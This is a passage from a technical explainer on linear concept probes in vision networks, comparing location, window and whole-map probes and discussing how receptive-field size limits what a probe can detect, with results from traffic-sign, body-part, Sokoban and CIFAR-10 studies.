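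Dropping the thresholds had no effect on the results and saved a lot of memory, since calculating them had meant holding the activations of the whole dataset at once. This made it possible to probe Mask R-CNN, a much larger network that finds and outlines objects. The new probes worked well for most body parts, though they still struggled with hands and feet in the two smaller networks. Schwalbe suspected the masks, which she had generated from rough skeleton annotations, and the metric. Set IoU is harsh on small objects: a prediction one pixel too wide on every side scores 0.96 for a square 100 pixels wide, but only 0.69 for one 10 pixels wide. (She also tested whether the probes depended on the person's size in the picture, and found that they mostly didn't.)

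A score below 0.05 on object parts therefore reflects the 2018 training settings rather than location probes in general. In 2025, Schwalbe and colleagues still skipped the thresholds and used AdamW, a variant of Adam, but they trained with a standard weighted cross-entropy, which they describe as more stable than the original loss. They also scaled maps and masks to 80×80 pixels to save computing time. At 50×50, however, Mikriukov and colleagues found that some small objects vanished from the masks, leaving the probe nothing to learn.

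### Location probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Net2Vec's design to inspect networks. Mikriukov and colleagues consider it the state of the art for concept segmentation and compare it with a version that trains a separate vector for every image. Schwalbe and colleagues applied the design to seven networks, including three transformers, to test whether the probes rely on the background behind an object. Researchers also still use Broden. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took the images and masks for their 148 concepts from it, and *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses its labels to name directions that an algorithm found without labels.

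Location probes have also become a standard benchmark for general-purpose image models. Most of these models are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and produce a vector for each one. *DINOv3* (2025) keeps the model fixed and trains a linear layer on these vectors to assign each patch to a class such as "wall" or "car". The score is the IoU averaged over the classes. On ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, DINOv3 beat earlier models trained without labels by more than 6 percentage points. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports 53.5% for a newer model on the same test, 1.3 points below a version of DINOv3.

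The classifier in *DDMS* (2026) is almost the same as Net2Vec's without the thresholds. It predicts classes on the coarse grid, upsamples the result and is trained with cross-entropy. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a 1×1 convolution to predict depth. These classifiers are deliberately simple. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) argues that when the classifier is a single linear layer, a difference in scores must come from the model's features rather than the classifier's own capacity.

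These benchmarks measure how much a weighted sum can extract at each position, but researchers use them mainly for the score and rarely examine the weights as concept directions. They also provide little evidence about receptive fields in convolutional layers, because a patch's vector in most vision transformers can draw on the whole image from the first layers.

Medical researchers use the same test on convolutional features. *ConceptVAE* (2025) uses a linear convolution on a fixed network to outline the chambers of the heart in ultrasound images, and compares 1×1 kernels (a location probe) with 3×3 kernels (a window probe). The larger kernel reduced the Dice loss slightly, from 0.49 to 0.47, when the probe used all the features, and from 0.66 to 0.52 when it used only the features that describe local style.

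## Third view: give the classifier a window as large as the concept

A location probe uses only the C numbers at one location. If those numbers describe just part of a concept, the probe may also respond to other things that share that part. Schwalbe and Schels dealt with this by enlarging the probe to cover the whole concept.

### Concepts for a safety case

Schwalbe and Schels, who worked at the car parts supplier Continental, wanted to build safety cases for neural networks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, are poor at finding systematic faults in neural networks, so Schwalbe and Schels wanted a safety case to include evidence that the network represents the right concepts internally. For instance, a network that reads speed limit signs has to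 detect digits and tell them apart.

Probes could provide that evidence. Engineers could then write formal rules about the concepts, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", use existing solvers to check whether the network satisfies them, and retrain it if it doesn't. They could also split the network at a layer where the concepts are readable and assess the smaller parts separately. None of this works with a probe that recognises only part of a concept, since a rule about the digit "3" is not much use if the probe also responds to "5".

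### The traffic-sign experiment

For a first test, Schwalbe and Schels trained a small classifier on 48×48-pixel images of 15 classes of German traffic signs. It had four blocks, each with a 3×3 convolution, ReLU and 2×2 max pooling, followed by dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. Its accuracy was 98.2%. The concepts were the digits on five kinds of speed limit sign. These signs look so uniform that the researchers could assign each digit a fixed position instead of outlining it in every image.

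The window probe reads a block 3 locations wide and 4 high from the third convolutional layer's activation map. Like Net2Vec's probe, it is a convolution with one kernel, but its concept vector has 12 × C entries instead of C.

Schwalbe and Schels write that the larger window "proved to be necessary". When stretched to the size of the image, the window had to cover the whole digit, or at least enough to identify it. Their example is that "3" and "5" have the same lower half, so a probe whose window covers only that half can't distinguish them.

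The researchers also changed what the probe predicts. A Net2Vec probe learns to mark every pixel of the concept, while the new probe predicts, for each location, whether it is the centre of a window that contains the digit. It should therefore respond in the middle of a "3" but not over the rest of it. To compare the output with the digit's true area, they scaled it up to image size and expanded each response.

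This target was difficult to learn. The table shows the average set IoU for the digit "3" over ten runs. In the runs with pretraining, the researchers first trained the probe on single windows, half of which contained the digit. The probe reached an average accuracy of 91% on this task.

| Loss | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 0.473 |
| Mean squared error | 0.025 | 0.423 |
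| Variant of Net2Vec's loss, weighted | 0.138 | 0.308 |
| Smooth IoU | 0.325 | 0.264 |

The smooth IoU loss is the negative of the set IoU, computed with the probe's probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions and with 1 added to both the overlap and the union. It was the only loss in the table that worked reasonably well from a random start. Schwalbe and Schels suggest that the other losses take too little account of distance. Cross-entropy penalises a response next to the true centre as heavily as one in the far corner of the image, so it gives the probe little guidance towards the right place. When pretraining provides a good starting point, cross-entropy does best of all the losses.

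### How far the window reaches

A window's receptive field follows from that of a single location. If a location's receptive field is r pixels wide, neighbouring locations are d pixels apart and the window is k locations wide, then the window's receptive field has width

R = r + (k − 1) × d

The same formula gives its height. The third convolution of the traffic-sign network has the same r = 18 and d = 4 as the earlier three-block example, so the window's receptive field is 26 pixels wide and 18 + 3×4 = 30 pixels high. Schwalbe and Schels don't state whether they read the activation map before or after the pooling step that follows the convolution, which makes quite a difference (the footprints assume padded convolutions):

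| Map | Receptive field of one location | Receptive field of the window | Footprint of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pooling | 18×18 | 26×30 | 12×16 |
| After pooling | 22×22 | 38×46 | 24×32 |

A footprint of 24×32 pixels would cover half the width of the image and two thirds of its height. That seems large for one digit on a sign with two or three, so they probably read the map before pooling.

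They require the window's footprint to cover the digit. But a single location already has a receptive field of 18×18 pixels, larger than the whole window's footprint of 12×16. If a digit just fills the footprint, a location in the middle of the digit can depend on all the digit's pixels. The example of the shared lower half therefore doesn't show that a location probe must fail.

It might still fail in practice, because a pixel's influence falls off with its distance from the centre of the receptive field. According to Luo and colleagues, the falloff follows a bell curve. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes this to central pixels having more paths through the network. In the traffic-sign network, a pixel in the corner of the 18×18 region has one path to the location, while a pixel in the centre has 81. The top of a "3" could easily have too little influence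 on a location in the middle of the digit.

Net2Vec's target makes the task harder for a location probe, because the probe has to mark the whole digit, including the bottom. Suppose the digit is 16 pixels tall. The receptive field of a location over the lowest 4 pixels extends 7 pixels further up, so it covers 11 of the 16 rows, and the upper ones affect the activation only weakly. This makes it harder to tell "3" from "5". The new target removes much of this difficulty for any probe, because only the location in the middle has to respond.

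Schwalbe and Schels changed the window and the target together, and they report no scores for other window sizes. The obvious comparison was a 1×1 kernel trained on the new target. The choice of loss may also have affected the result, since the same window scored from 0.025 to 0.473 depending on how they trained it. When Schwalbe later revised Net2Vec, location probes that had looked useless for body parts worked well with better training settings. The claim that the window was necessary is plausible for this layer, but the published results don't establish it.

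### Faces with the parts in the wrong place

The window design has an attraction that doesn't depend on this question, which is that it gives each object a position. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, used it to explain networks that distinguish normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. At each location, their probe predicts whether the window centred there lies over one of these parts. A window counts as lying over a part if their overlap exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.5 for noses to 0.8 for mouths. (If the threshold is too high, a small part may have no matching window at all.)

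Rabold and colleagues converted the probes' outputs into positions and used a program that learns logical rules from examples. For VGG-16, the program learned the rule that an image is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. This rule matched the network's output on 99.6% of the test images.

The probes were less impressive, with a best set IoU between about 0.2 and 0.35 for each part and network, measured against the window-based targets. The faces were also an easy case for a fixed window, since each part was roughly the same size in every picture. Rabold and colleagues point out that their method needs this consistency in size, and suggest training separate probes for near and distant objects and merging the results. They too report no comparison with a 1×1 kernel.

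### A direct test on body parts

In 2021, Schwalbe tested whether probe kernels matched to the size of body parts would do better than 1×1 kernels in AlexNet and VGG-16. She worried that a probe much smaller than its concept would rely on texture, for example by detecting skin instead of arms.

A matched kernel only makes sense if the body part has a fairly constant size, so she first sorted the photographs by how large the person appeared. She estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between labelled points on the body, such as the shoulders and elbows. This gave her three usable categories, "far", "middle" and "close", and heights within each differed by at most a factor of two. As fractions of the average person's height, the matched kernels were 0.3 high by 0.1 wide for a leg, 0.1×0.1 for hands and feet, and 0.04×0.04 for eyes.

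For each category, Schwalbe compared three probes on test images from that category:

- a 1×1 kernel trained on people of all sizes;
- a 1×1 kernel trained only on that category;
- a matched kernel trained only on that category.

The matched kernels improved some results but rarely changed which layer was best for a concept. Schwalbe concluded that they were unnecessary. Training a 1×1 kernel on only one size category sometimes made it worse on that category, so people of other sizes must have provided useful examples.

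She then compared the 1×1 probes' vectors. In the best layers, the vector for each size category had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and "far" differed from it the most. No weighted sum of the three category vectors had a similarity above 0.95 with the vector for all sizes. The network thus seems to represent near and distant arms in similar but not identical directions. This suggests that a probe doesn't need a different window for each size, but the evidence is indirect because all of these vectors come from 1×1 kernels.

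The direct comparison is also limited because, in late layers, the matched kernels for small body parts were probably almost the same as the 1×1 kernels. Probes generally worked best in these layers. If a person is half as tall as a 224-pixel image, the matched kernel for the leg should cover about 34×11 pixels. One location in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a footprint about 17 pixels wide, so this kernel is only two locations tall and one wide. The kernel for a hand should cover 11×11 pixels, which is less than one location. The comparison is more informative about legs, arms and earlier layers.

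### Location and window probes in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network is convolutional and recurrent, so it keeps its activations from one move to the next and updates them. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and runs through all three layers three times before every move. There is no pooling between layers, so each layer has 8×8 locations, one for each square of the board.

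Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts: the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A 1×1 probe needs 32 weights for each value, or 160 in total, and a 3×3 probe needs 1,440.

They also trained both kinds of probe on the raw board, where seven numbers per square record whether it holds a wall, a box and so on. This baseline shows how well a probe can predict the concept from the board alone.

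Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could get a high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For a single value such as "up", the F1 score is 2PQ/(P + Q), where P is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct and Q is the share of the true "up" squares that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five values:

| Input to the probe | Player's direction, 1×1 | Player's direction, 3×3 | Box's direction, 1×1 | Box's direction, 3×3 |
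|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The larger window roughly doubled the score on the raw board but added 0.01 to 0.08 on the network's activations. Probes with 5×5 and 7×7 windows showed the same pattern. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network stores these concepts at individual locations rather than spreading them over neighbouring ones, and used 1×1 probes for most of their other experiments.

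In layers 1 and 3, the 3×3 window closed about half of the gap between the box probes' scores and a perfect score, so the paper somewhat understates the improvement by calling it minimal. Still, a 1×1 probe on any layer did far better than a 3×3 probe on the raw board, so most of the information must be available at the location itself.

The vectors from the 1×1 probes also influenced the network's play. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the network failed all of them without extra time to compute. When they added the probes' vectors to the activations at one or two important squares, the network could solve levels it had failed.

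Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, offer a possible explanation for the window's remaining advantage. They examined a separately trained network with the same basic design and found that individual channels store the planned moves. Many of these channels are shifted relative to the board, so the activation for one square appears a square or two away. A 3×3 probe can correct for a one-square shift that a 1×1 probe can't. If the network of Bush and colleagues has similar shifts, some of the window's gain comes from correcting them rather than from any need to see more of the board.

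### When one location is enough

The results from traffic signs, body parts and Sokoban are compatible if what matters is how much context the network has already gathered into each location. The concept's size in the image doesn't reliably indicate this. A planned route in Sokoban can cross the entire board, yet a single location contains most of the information about the route's direction at the corresponding square.

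Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the information gets there. The network starts its plan at the boxes and the targets, and its 3×3 kernels extend the plan from one square to the next. When a path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along the path and delete its last few steps. Nine convolutions in a row can carry information nine squares in any direction, which is further than the board is wide. The network also feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into every location.

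The traffic-sign classifier had less opportunity to do this by its third convolution, which is still fairly early and has a receptive field of 18 pixels. It also had less need to assemble a digit at one location, because the dense layers at the end can combine information from all locations. In the late layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, each location can use information from most of the image, which may be why Schwalbe saw little benefit from larger kernels.

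A second network from Bush and colleagues, which has nine layers and runs through them only once per move, shows the change within a single model. It represented the box's direction robustly only in layers 6 to 8, and the player's direction only in layers 8 and 9. In these layers, 1×1 probes clearly beat the raw-board baseline and the 3×3 window added little. So a finding that one location is enough applies to a particular layer, and probing an earlier layer of the same network may require a window.

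A larger window's success can be hard to interpret, however. Bush and colleagues also trained a network on a small version of Pac-Man and probed for the squares that the player would visit over the next 16 moves. The 3×3 probes did hardly better than 1×1 probes at predicting whether the player would visit a square, but much better at predicting the direction of the visit. The network may spread the direction over several neighbouring locations. Or it may store only which squares are on the route, and the 3×3 probe may work out the direction by checking which neighbouring square is also on it. The network then wouldn't represent the direction itself, at least not in that form. Bush and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

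The raw-input baseline helps show what the probe contributes. If a window helps as much on raw input as on the activations, the probe may be computing the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations. None of the image studies with window probes reports such a baseline.

For some quantities, even a large window is too small. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of its future reward, a single number for the whole board. Depending on the layer, probes with access to every location explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this number. Probes on the average over all locations explained 95.2% to 99.5%, while probes on single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers think the first two kinds of probe indirectly count the squares the player will visit.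 Every step slightly reduces the reward, so the count almost determines the estimate. Counting requires a sum over the board, and the average over all locations is proportional to that sum.

Giving the probe the whole board doesn't always help, though. Bush and colleagues trained whole-map probes with 10,240 weights to predict the player's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes beat the raw-board baseline only slightly. The network seems to organise its plan by square rather than by move number, so there was no simple list of future actions for a larger probe to decode.

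### The price of a larger window

A 3×4 window has twelve times as many weights as a location probe but the same number of training images, so it loses part of the location probe's main advantage. Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half of their probes' weights to zero without making the probes worse, and doing so sometimes improved them. Many of the weights in their window were therefore unnecessary, but we can't tell from this whether a smaller window would have been enough.

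A probe with more weights can also pick up more irrelevant correlations. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, earlier probes on their Sokoban network had this problem even with single squares as input, putting weight both on the channels that store the plan and on channels that merely correlate with it. Changing the activations along the probe's vector for the player's direction redirected the player in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when the researchers changed the plan's channels directly. A probe with a 3×3 window would have nine times as many inputs in which to find such correlations.

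Window probes for concepts of different sizes also have vectors of different lengths. If the window for "leg" is 4×2 locations and the one for "foot" is 2×2, their vectors have 8C and 4C entries, so their cosine similarity is undefined. Schwalbe lists this as a drawback of matched kernels. With 1×1 kernels, she could check whether the network represents related body parts in similar directions, and found that "hand" was close to "arm" and "foot" to "leg". An engineer who wants to use that check as evidence in a safety case has to use the same window for every concept, and so can't match each window to the size of its concept.

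## Does the layer's receptive field limit which concepts a probe can find?

A probe can't respond to pixels that its inputs don't depend on. In early layers, this rules out some concepts, whether the probe reads a single location or the whole activation map. In late layers, the receptive field often covers the whole image, which removes this limit. Most of the experimental evidence is about how probe accuracy changes from layer to layer, which is harder to interpret because other properties also change with depth.

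### What one location can't detect

If two images are identical inside one location's receptive field and different everywhere else, the network computes the same C numbers at that location for both. A location probe therefore gives both images the same score, whatever its weights. If the right answer differs between the two images, the probe must get one of them wrong, and more training images or a non-linear probe wouldn't help.

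The third convolution of the three-block example network has a receptive field of 18×18 pixels. Suppose an image shows a bicycle whose wheels are 12 pixels wide, with a 12-pixel gap between them. A receptive field centred on the front wheel extends only three pixels beyond it on each side, so painting out the rear wheel doesn't change the activations at that location. A probe there may detect "wheel", but it can't detect whether there is a second one.

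A probe on a layer whose receptive field is too small to cover a whole bicycle could still do well on "bicycle" in ordinary photographs, because it can learn local signs such as the fork and the kind of tyre that usually come with a bicycle's front wheel. The receptive field limits the evidence available to the probe but doesn't necessarily limit its accuracy.

The argument also assumes that the layer is local. An attention layer mixes information from all locations, so each output can depend on the whole image. Some convolutional networks contain operations with the same effect. Squeeze-and-excitation modules average each channel over the map and use the averages to rescale the channels. Group normalisation subtracts a mean taken over all locations. The receptive field formula includes only kernel sizes and strides, so it doesn't account for either operation.

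### What a sum over locations can't detect

A whole-map probe has access to every location, so its inputs jointly depend on the whole image. But all it does is add up a separate score from each location:

s = b + Σ_i Σ_j v_ij · z_ij

Suppose every image has one coloured square on the left and one on the right, always in the same places and on the same background. Suppose also that no location's receptive field touches both squares. In the example network, 17 pixels between the squares are enough to guarantee this. Each term in the sum then depends on the left square, on the right square or on neither, so the score splits into two parts:

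s(left, right) = g(left) + h(right)

Now let the concept be "the squares have the same colour", with red and blue as the only colours. Whatever g and h are,

s(red, red) + s(blue, blue) = s(red, blue) + s(blue, red)

because both sides equal g(red) + g(blue) + h(red) + h(blue). A correct probe would need two positive scores on the left side and two negative scores on the right, and a positive number can't equal a negative one. So no whole-map probe on this layer can detect that the squares match.

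It can get at most three of the four images right. For example, let g(red) = −1, g(blue) = 2, h(red) = 2 and h(blue) = −1:

| Left square | Right square | Score | Probe's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | −1 + 2 = 1 | Same | Yes |
| Blue | Blue | 2 − 1 = 1 | Same | Yes |
| Red | Blue | −1 − 1 = −2 | Different | Yes |
| Blue | Red | 2 + 2 = 4 | Same | No |

The image that the probe gets wrong has the highest score of all.

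In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) describe the same obstacle for combinations of concepts rather than locations. In their example, symptoms A and B together justify a diagnosis, as do C and D, but mixed pairs such as A and C don't. No weighted sum of the four symptoms can separate the two valid pairs from all the mixed ones.

Instead of linear probes, they use a concept classifier that copies the structure of the network's remaining layers, starts from the network's weights and is then retrained to detect the concept. This classifier could compare the two squares if the remaining layers are able to. But its success would show that the later layers could compute the match, not that the match is already present in the layer under study.

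A probe that computes a plain sum can still detect many concepts whose parts are far apart. For example, it can detect "both squares are red" by giving each red square 1 point and using a threshold of 1.5. A whole-map probe can even detect "the red square is to the left of the blue one" when the squares move around. Its weights can make the score equal to the blue square's horizontal position minus the red square's, which is positive exactly when red is on the left. But it can't detect "the squares are at the same height". The same proof applies, with two heights in place of the two colours.

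### What pooling and windows change

Average pooling has the same limit. A probe on each channel's average is a whole-map probe with the same weights at every location, so its score is still a sum over locations. Pooling also discards position. If no receptive field reaches both squares, swapping them leaves the averages unchanged (apart from effects at the image border), so the probe can't detect even "red is to the left of blue".

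Max pooling avoids this limit. Suppose one channel is 1 wherever there is red and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for blue. After max pooling, each channel records whether its colour appears anywhere in the image. The score 1.5 − red − blue is then 0.5 for two squares of the same colour and −0.5 for two different ones, which classifies all four images correctly. This works because taking a maximum isn't linear, so two red squares give the same value as one. The comparison happens in the pooling step, so a max-pooled probe can succeed on such a concept even if the network itself never compares the squares.

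A window probe covers more of the image than a location probe, but it still adds up scores from single locations. It can therefore combine evidence for the upper and lower halves of a digit, but it can't compare two parts if no single location's receptive field contains both, even when the window covers them.

### How much of the receptive field matters

The proofs use the full, nominal receptive field, which includes a pixel if even one weak path connects it to the location. Luo and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel influences the output by using a derivative, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly.

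The simplest case is a stack of convolutions with stride 1, no ReLU and equal weights. Each pixel's influence is then proportional to its number of paths to the output. Along one dimension, two layers with kernels of width 3 have a receptive field 5 pixels wide, and the pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. In general, the path counts for n layers of width k are the coefficients of

(1 + x + … + x^(k−1))^n

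As n grows, these coefficients approach a bell curve with standard deviation √(n(k² − 1)/12). The nominal width, n(k − 1) + 1, grows linearly with n, but the bell curve widens only with √n, so deeper networks use a smaller fraction of their nominal receptive field. With 20 layers of width 3, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, and the middle 15 pixels have about 95% of the influence. With 80 layers, it is 161 pixels wide, and the middle 29 have about 95%.

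Luo and colleagues extended the result to random weights and, with some simplifying assumptions, to ReLU. They also found that downsampling and dilation (spreading a kernel's weights over a wider area) enlarge the effective receptive field, and that skip connections, which carry activations past a group of layers, shrink it.

Training also enlarges the effective receptive field. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, it grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150. The nominal receptive field was 505 pixels wide, so the effective one still covered less than a tenth of its area. A second ResNet classified images 32 pixels wide and had a nominal receptive field of 74 pixels, but even after training, its effective receptive field didn't quite fill the image.

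Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the sizes in a different way. They took the images that activated a channel most strongly and covered one small patch at a time, 11×11 pixels in size, which gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image. The patches that changed the activation a lot marked the region that mattered. They did this for two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise scenes:

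| Layer | Nominal width (pixels) | Measured width, object network | Measured width, scene network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

The nominal and measured receptive fields are almost the same size in the first pooling layer. By the fifth, the measured field covers only about 13% of the nominal area. A face 150 pixels wide fits easily inside the nominal field there, but it is twice as wide as the typical measured field. Measured sizes also vary between channels, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in the last layer.

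These measurements show how strongly single channels react, so they don't set a hard limit for probes, which can combine hundreds of channels and give large weights to weak signals. Information from the edge of the receptive field may still be present, but it is harder to extract and easier to lose among other variation.

The nominal receptive field size sets a hard limit, but it is often larger than the image, as with ResNet-50. In *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, Richter and Pal (2022) give a size of 435 pixels for the last layer of ResNet-18, which usually takes images 224 pixels wide, and 3,079 pixels for EfficientNet-B7, with images 600 pixels wide.

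Large kernels make the nominal receptive field grow even faster. ConvNeXt, a 2022 family of networks, uses 7×7 kernels. Neighbouring locations in its last map are 32 pixels apart, so one 7×7 kernel on that map adds 6×32 = 192 pixels. According to Richter and Pal, the receptive field reaches 224 pixels, the width of the whole image, even along the path through ConvNeXt that widens it least.

Locations near the edge of the feature map cover less of the image because much of their receptive field falls on padding. A corner location's receptive field has to be nearly twice as wide as the image to cover all of it.

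### Accuracy by depth

If small receptive fields keep probes from detecting large concepts, accuracy on those concepts should rise with depth, while accuracy on colours should be high even in early layers. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they tested their concept classifiers on held-out images at different layers. Colours were easy to detect throughout the network, but objects and people were harder to detect in lower layers than in higher ones.

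But these were whole-map probes, which have access to the entire image at every layer, so the rise can't come from access to more of the image. It could come from each location combining a larger area, which gives the probe better features to sum. It could equally come from the extra non-linear steps, which would improve the features even if the receptive field stayed the same.

The average accuracy of Fong and Vedaldi's pooled probes over 1,189 concepts also rose with depth across AlexNet's five convolutional layers. But it dropped in the two fully connected layers that follow, even though every unit there can depend on the whole image. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that these layers are harder to probe because they have 4,096 units each and spread information more widely.

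In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained several copies of ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for "snakes" and "high-low frequency", a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. Probe accuracy for snakes rose all the way through the network, but accuracy for high-low frequency was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the end.

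A receptive field limit can't explain the fall in probe performance at later layers, because receptive fields don't shrink with depth. The later layers must have discarded the information or stored it in a form that is harder for a linear probe to extract. Konz and colleagues suggest that the network merges this information into more complex concepts related to its classes.

Both curves are flawed evidence about concept size. The validation set for high-low frequency had only 20 images, so each image changes accuracy by five percentage points. Konz and colleagues also chose the examples by how strongly they activated certain neurons in a fairly early layer of another network, which may favour a concept that is easiest to detect before the last layers. The snake images came from 17 of the classes ResNet-18 was trained to recognise. As the researchers point out, this alone could explain why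 accuracy kept rising, since training pushes the last layers to separate those classes.

### Where accuracy stops rising

Richter and colleagues made a more precise prediction in *Should You Go Deeper?*. They reasoned that a layer can add new context to a location only if the layer's input doesn't already cover the whole image. They named the first layer that fails this test the *border layer*. With r for the receptive field of a layer's input and i for the width of the image, it is the first layer for which

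r > i

In one experiment, researchers trained four VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten classes of images 32 pixels wide. In VGG-16, the receptive field is 40 pixels after the seventh convolution and 44 after the pooling step that follows, so the eighth convolution is the border layer, the first whose input already has a receptive field larger than the image. Probe accuracy rose up to about this point and then levelled off. The other three VGG networks showed the same pattern, as did networks trained on a second dataset with the same image size.

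The pattern alone doesn't separate the effect of receptive field from that of depth, but several variants come closer. In one, the researchers gave VGG-19 dilated kernels, which widen the receptive field without adding layers or weights. This moved the border layer earlier, and accuracy also levelled off earlier.

Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, changed the images and left the network's design alone. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to different sizes, which adds no detail:

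| Image width | Accuracy of the network | Where probe accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 84.6% | Mostly in the first two thirds of the layers |
| 224 pixels | 92.8% | Fairly evenly across the layers |
| 1,024 pixels | 86.8% | Mostly in the second half |

The 32-pixel images were also placed at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. Probe accuracy then changed from layer to layer much as it had for the original 32-pixel images, and quite differently than it had for images stretched to 160 pixels. The pattern therefore depended on the size of the object rather than the size of the whole picture. Because the number of layers was the same in every case, this is good evidence that the layer at which a class becomes readable depends on the object's size relative to the receptive field.

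Most of these probes used the whole activation map, averaged down to 4×4 locations if it was larger. For VGG-16, Richter and colleagues also trained probes at individual positions, which is closer to a location probe. In the fifth convolutional layer, probes were most accurate at the central positions and least accurate at the corners. In the border layer, whose map has 4×4 locations, probes at the four inner positions already matched the accuracy of the whole network. By the last layer, probes at all positions were about equally accurate. This fits the receptive field explanation, because receptive fields at the corners include more padding. However, the object usually fills the middle of a CIFAR-10 image, so probes at central positions would probably be more accurate even without this effect.

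### Several paths through the network

Networks with several paths complicate the rule, because one location combines information from receptive fields of different sizes. In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter and colleagues built two networks whose blocks add the outputs of a small-kernel path and a large-kernel path. They calculated one border layer from the largest receptive field at each layer and another from the smallest. Probe accuracy kept rising past the border layer for the largest receptive field and levelled off at the one for the smallest. The networks evidently didn't use all the available context as soon as they could.

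Skip connections have a similar effect, since they let information bypass the convolutions that would widen its receptive field. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept improving past the border layer calculated without the skip connections, and stopped at the one calculated from the path with the smallest receptive field. When the researchers removed the skip connections from ResNet-18, it behaved like the VGG networks.

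They also added attention modules, including squeeze-and-excitation, to ResNet-18. The accuracy curves barely changed and did not level off much sooner, even though these modules give every location some information about the whole image. The modules pass on only a summary of the feature map, such as one average per channel, which apparently can't replace combining nearby details step by step.

The border layer is a rule of thumb for where these networks finish their useful processing, not the first layer where a location can depend on the whole image. The path with the largest receptive field still sets the hard limit on what a probe could find.

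These probes also differ from concept probes because they predicted the network's own ten classes. Their accuracy levels off near the network's accuracy and could hardly go much higher. Training also pushes each network to make those classes readable by the end, but the training objective doesn't require this for "striped" or "wheel". Probe accuracy for a concept the network doesn't need may peak early, as it did for high-low frequency, or the concept may never become readable.

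Slowing the growth of a network's receptive field often improves classification. Removing two early downsampling steps from ResNet-34 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 92.2%. But this also made every later feature map four times as wide and four times as high, so the slower growth may not explain all of the improvement. Richter and Pal raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.1% to 78.5% by downsampling less, which took about four times as much computation.

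### Do concepts grow with the receptive field?

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) seems to offer direct evidence on concept size. Its method finds concepts without labels by dividing each image into regions based on a layer's activations and grouping similar regions from different images. It then measures how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next. The paper also compares the size of the regions with the receptive field.

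The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* reports average region sizes for four networks. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional, while MViT and ViT-b are transformers. RF is the receptive field's width in pixels, and size is the region's share of the image:

| Layer | ResNet-50: RF | ResNet-50: size | VGG-16: RF | VGG-16: size | MViT: RF | MViT: size | ViT-b: RF | ViT-b: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
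| 1 | 43 | 4.2% | 10 | 3.5% | 224 | 7.5% | 224 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 99 | 11.9% | 32 | 6.8% | 224 | 15.2% | 224 | 24.4% |
| 3 | 211 | 23.9% | 80 | 15.5% | 224 | 28.1% | 224 | 35.8% |
| 4 | 435 | 47.9% | 176 | 46.8% | 224 | 50.1% | 224 | 54.1% |

In the convolutional networks, the regions and receptive fields both grow with depth. The regions also grow in the transformers, where every layer can use the whole image, so their growth doesn't require a growing receptive field.

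The transformers may still combine information gradually, since a layer that can use distant parts of the image doesn't have to use them. Kowal and colleagues partly account for this elsewhere by replacing ViT-b's receptive field with its average attention distance.

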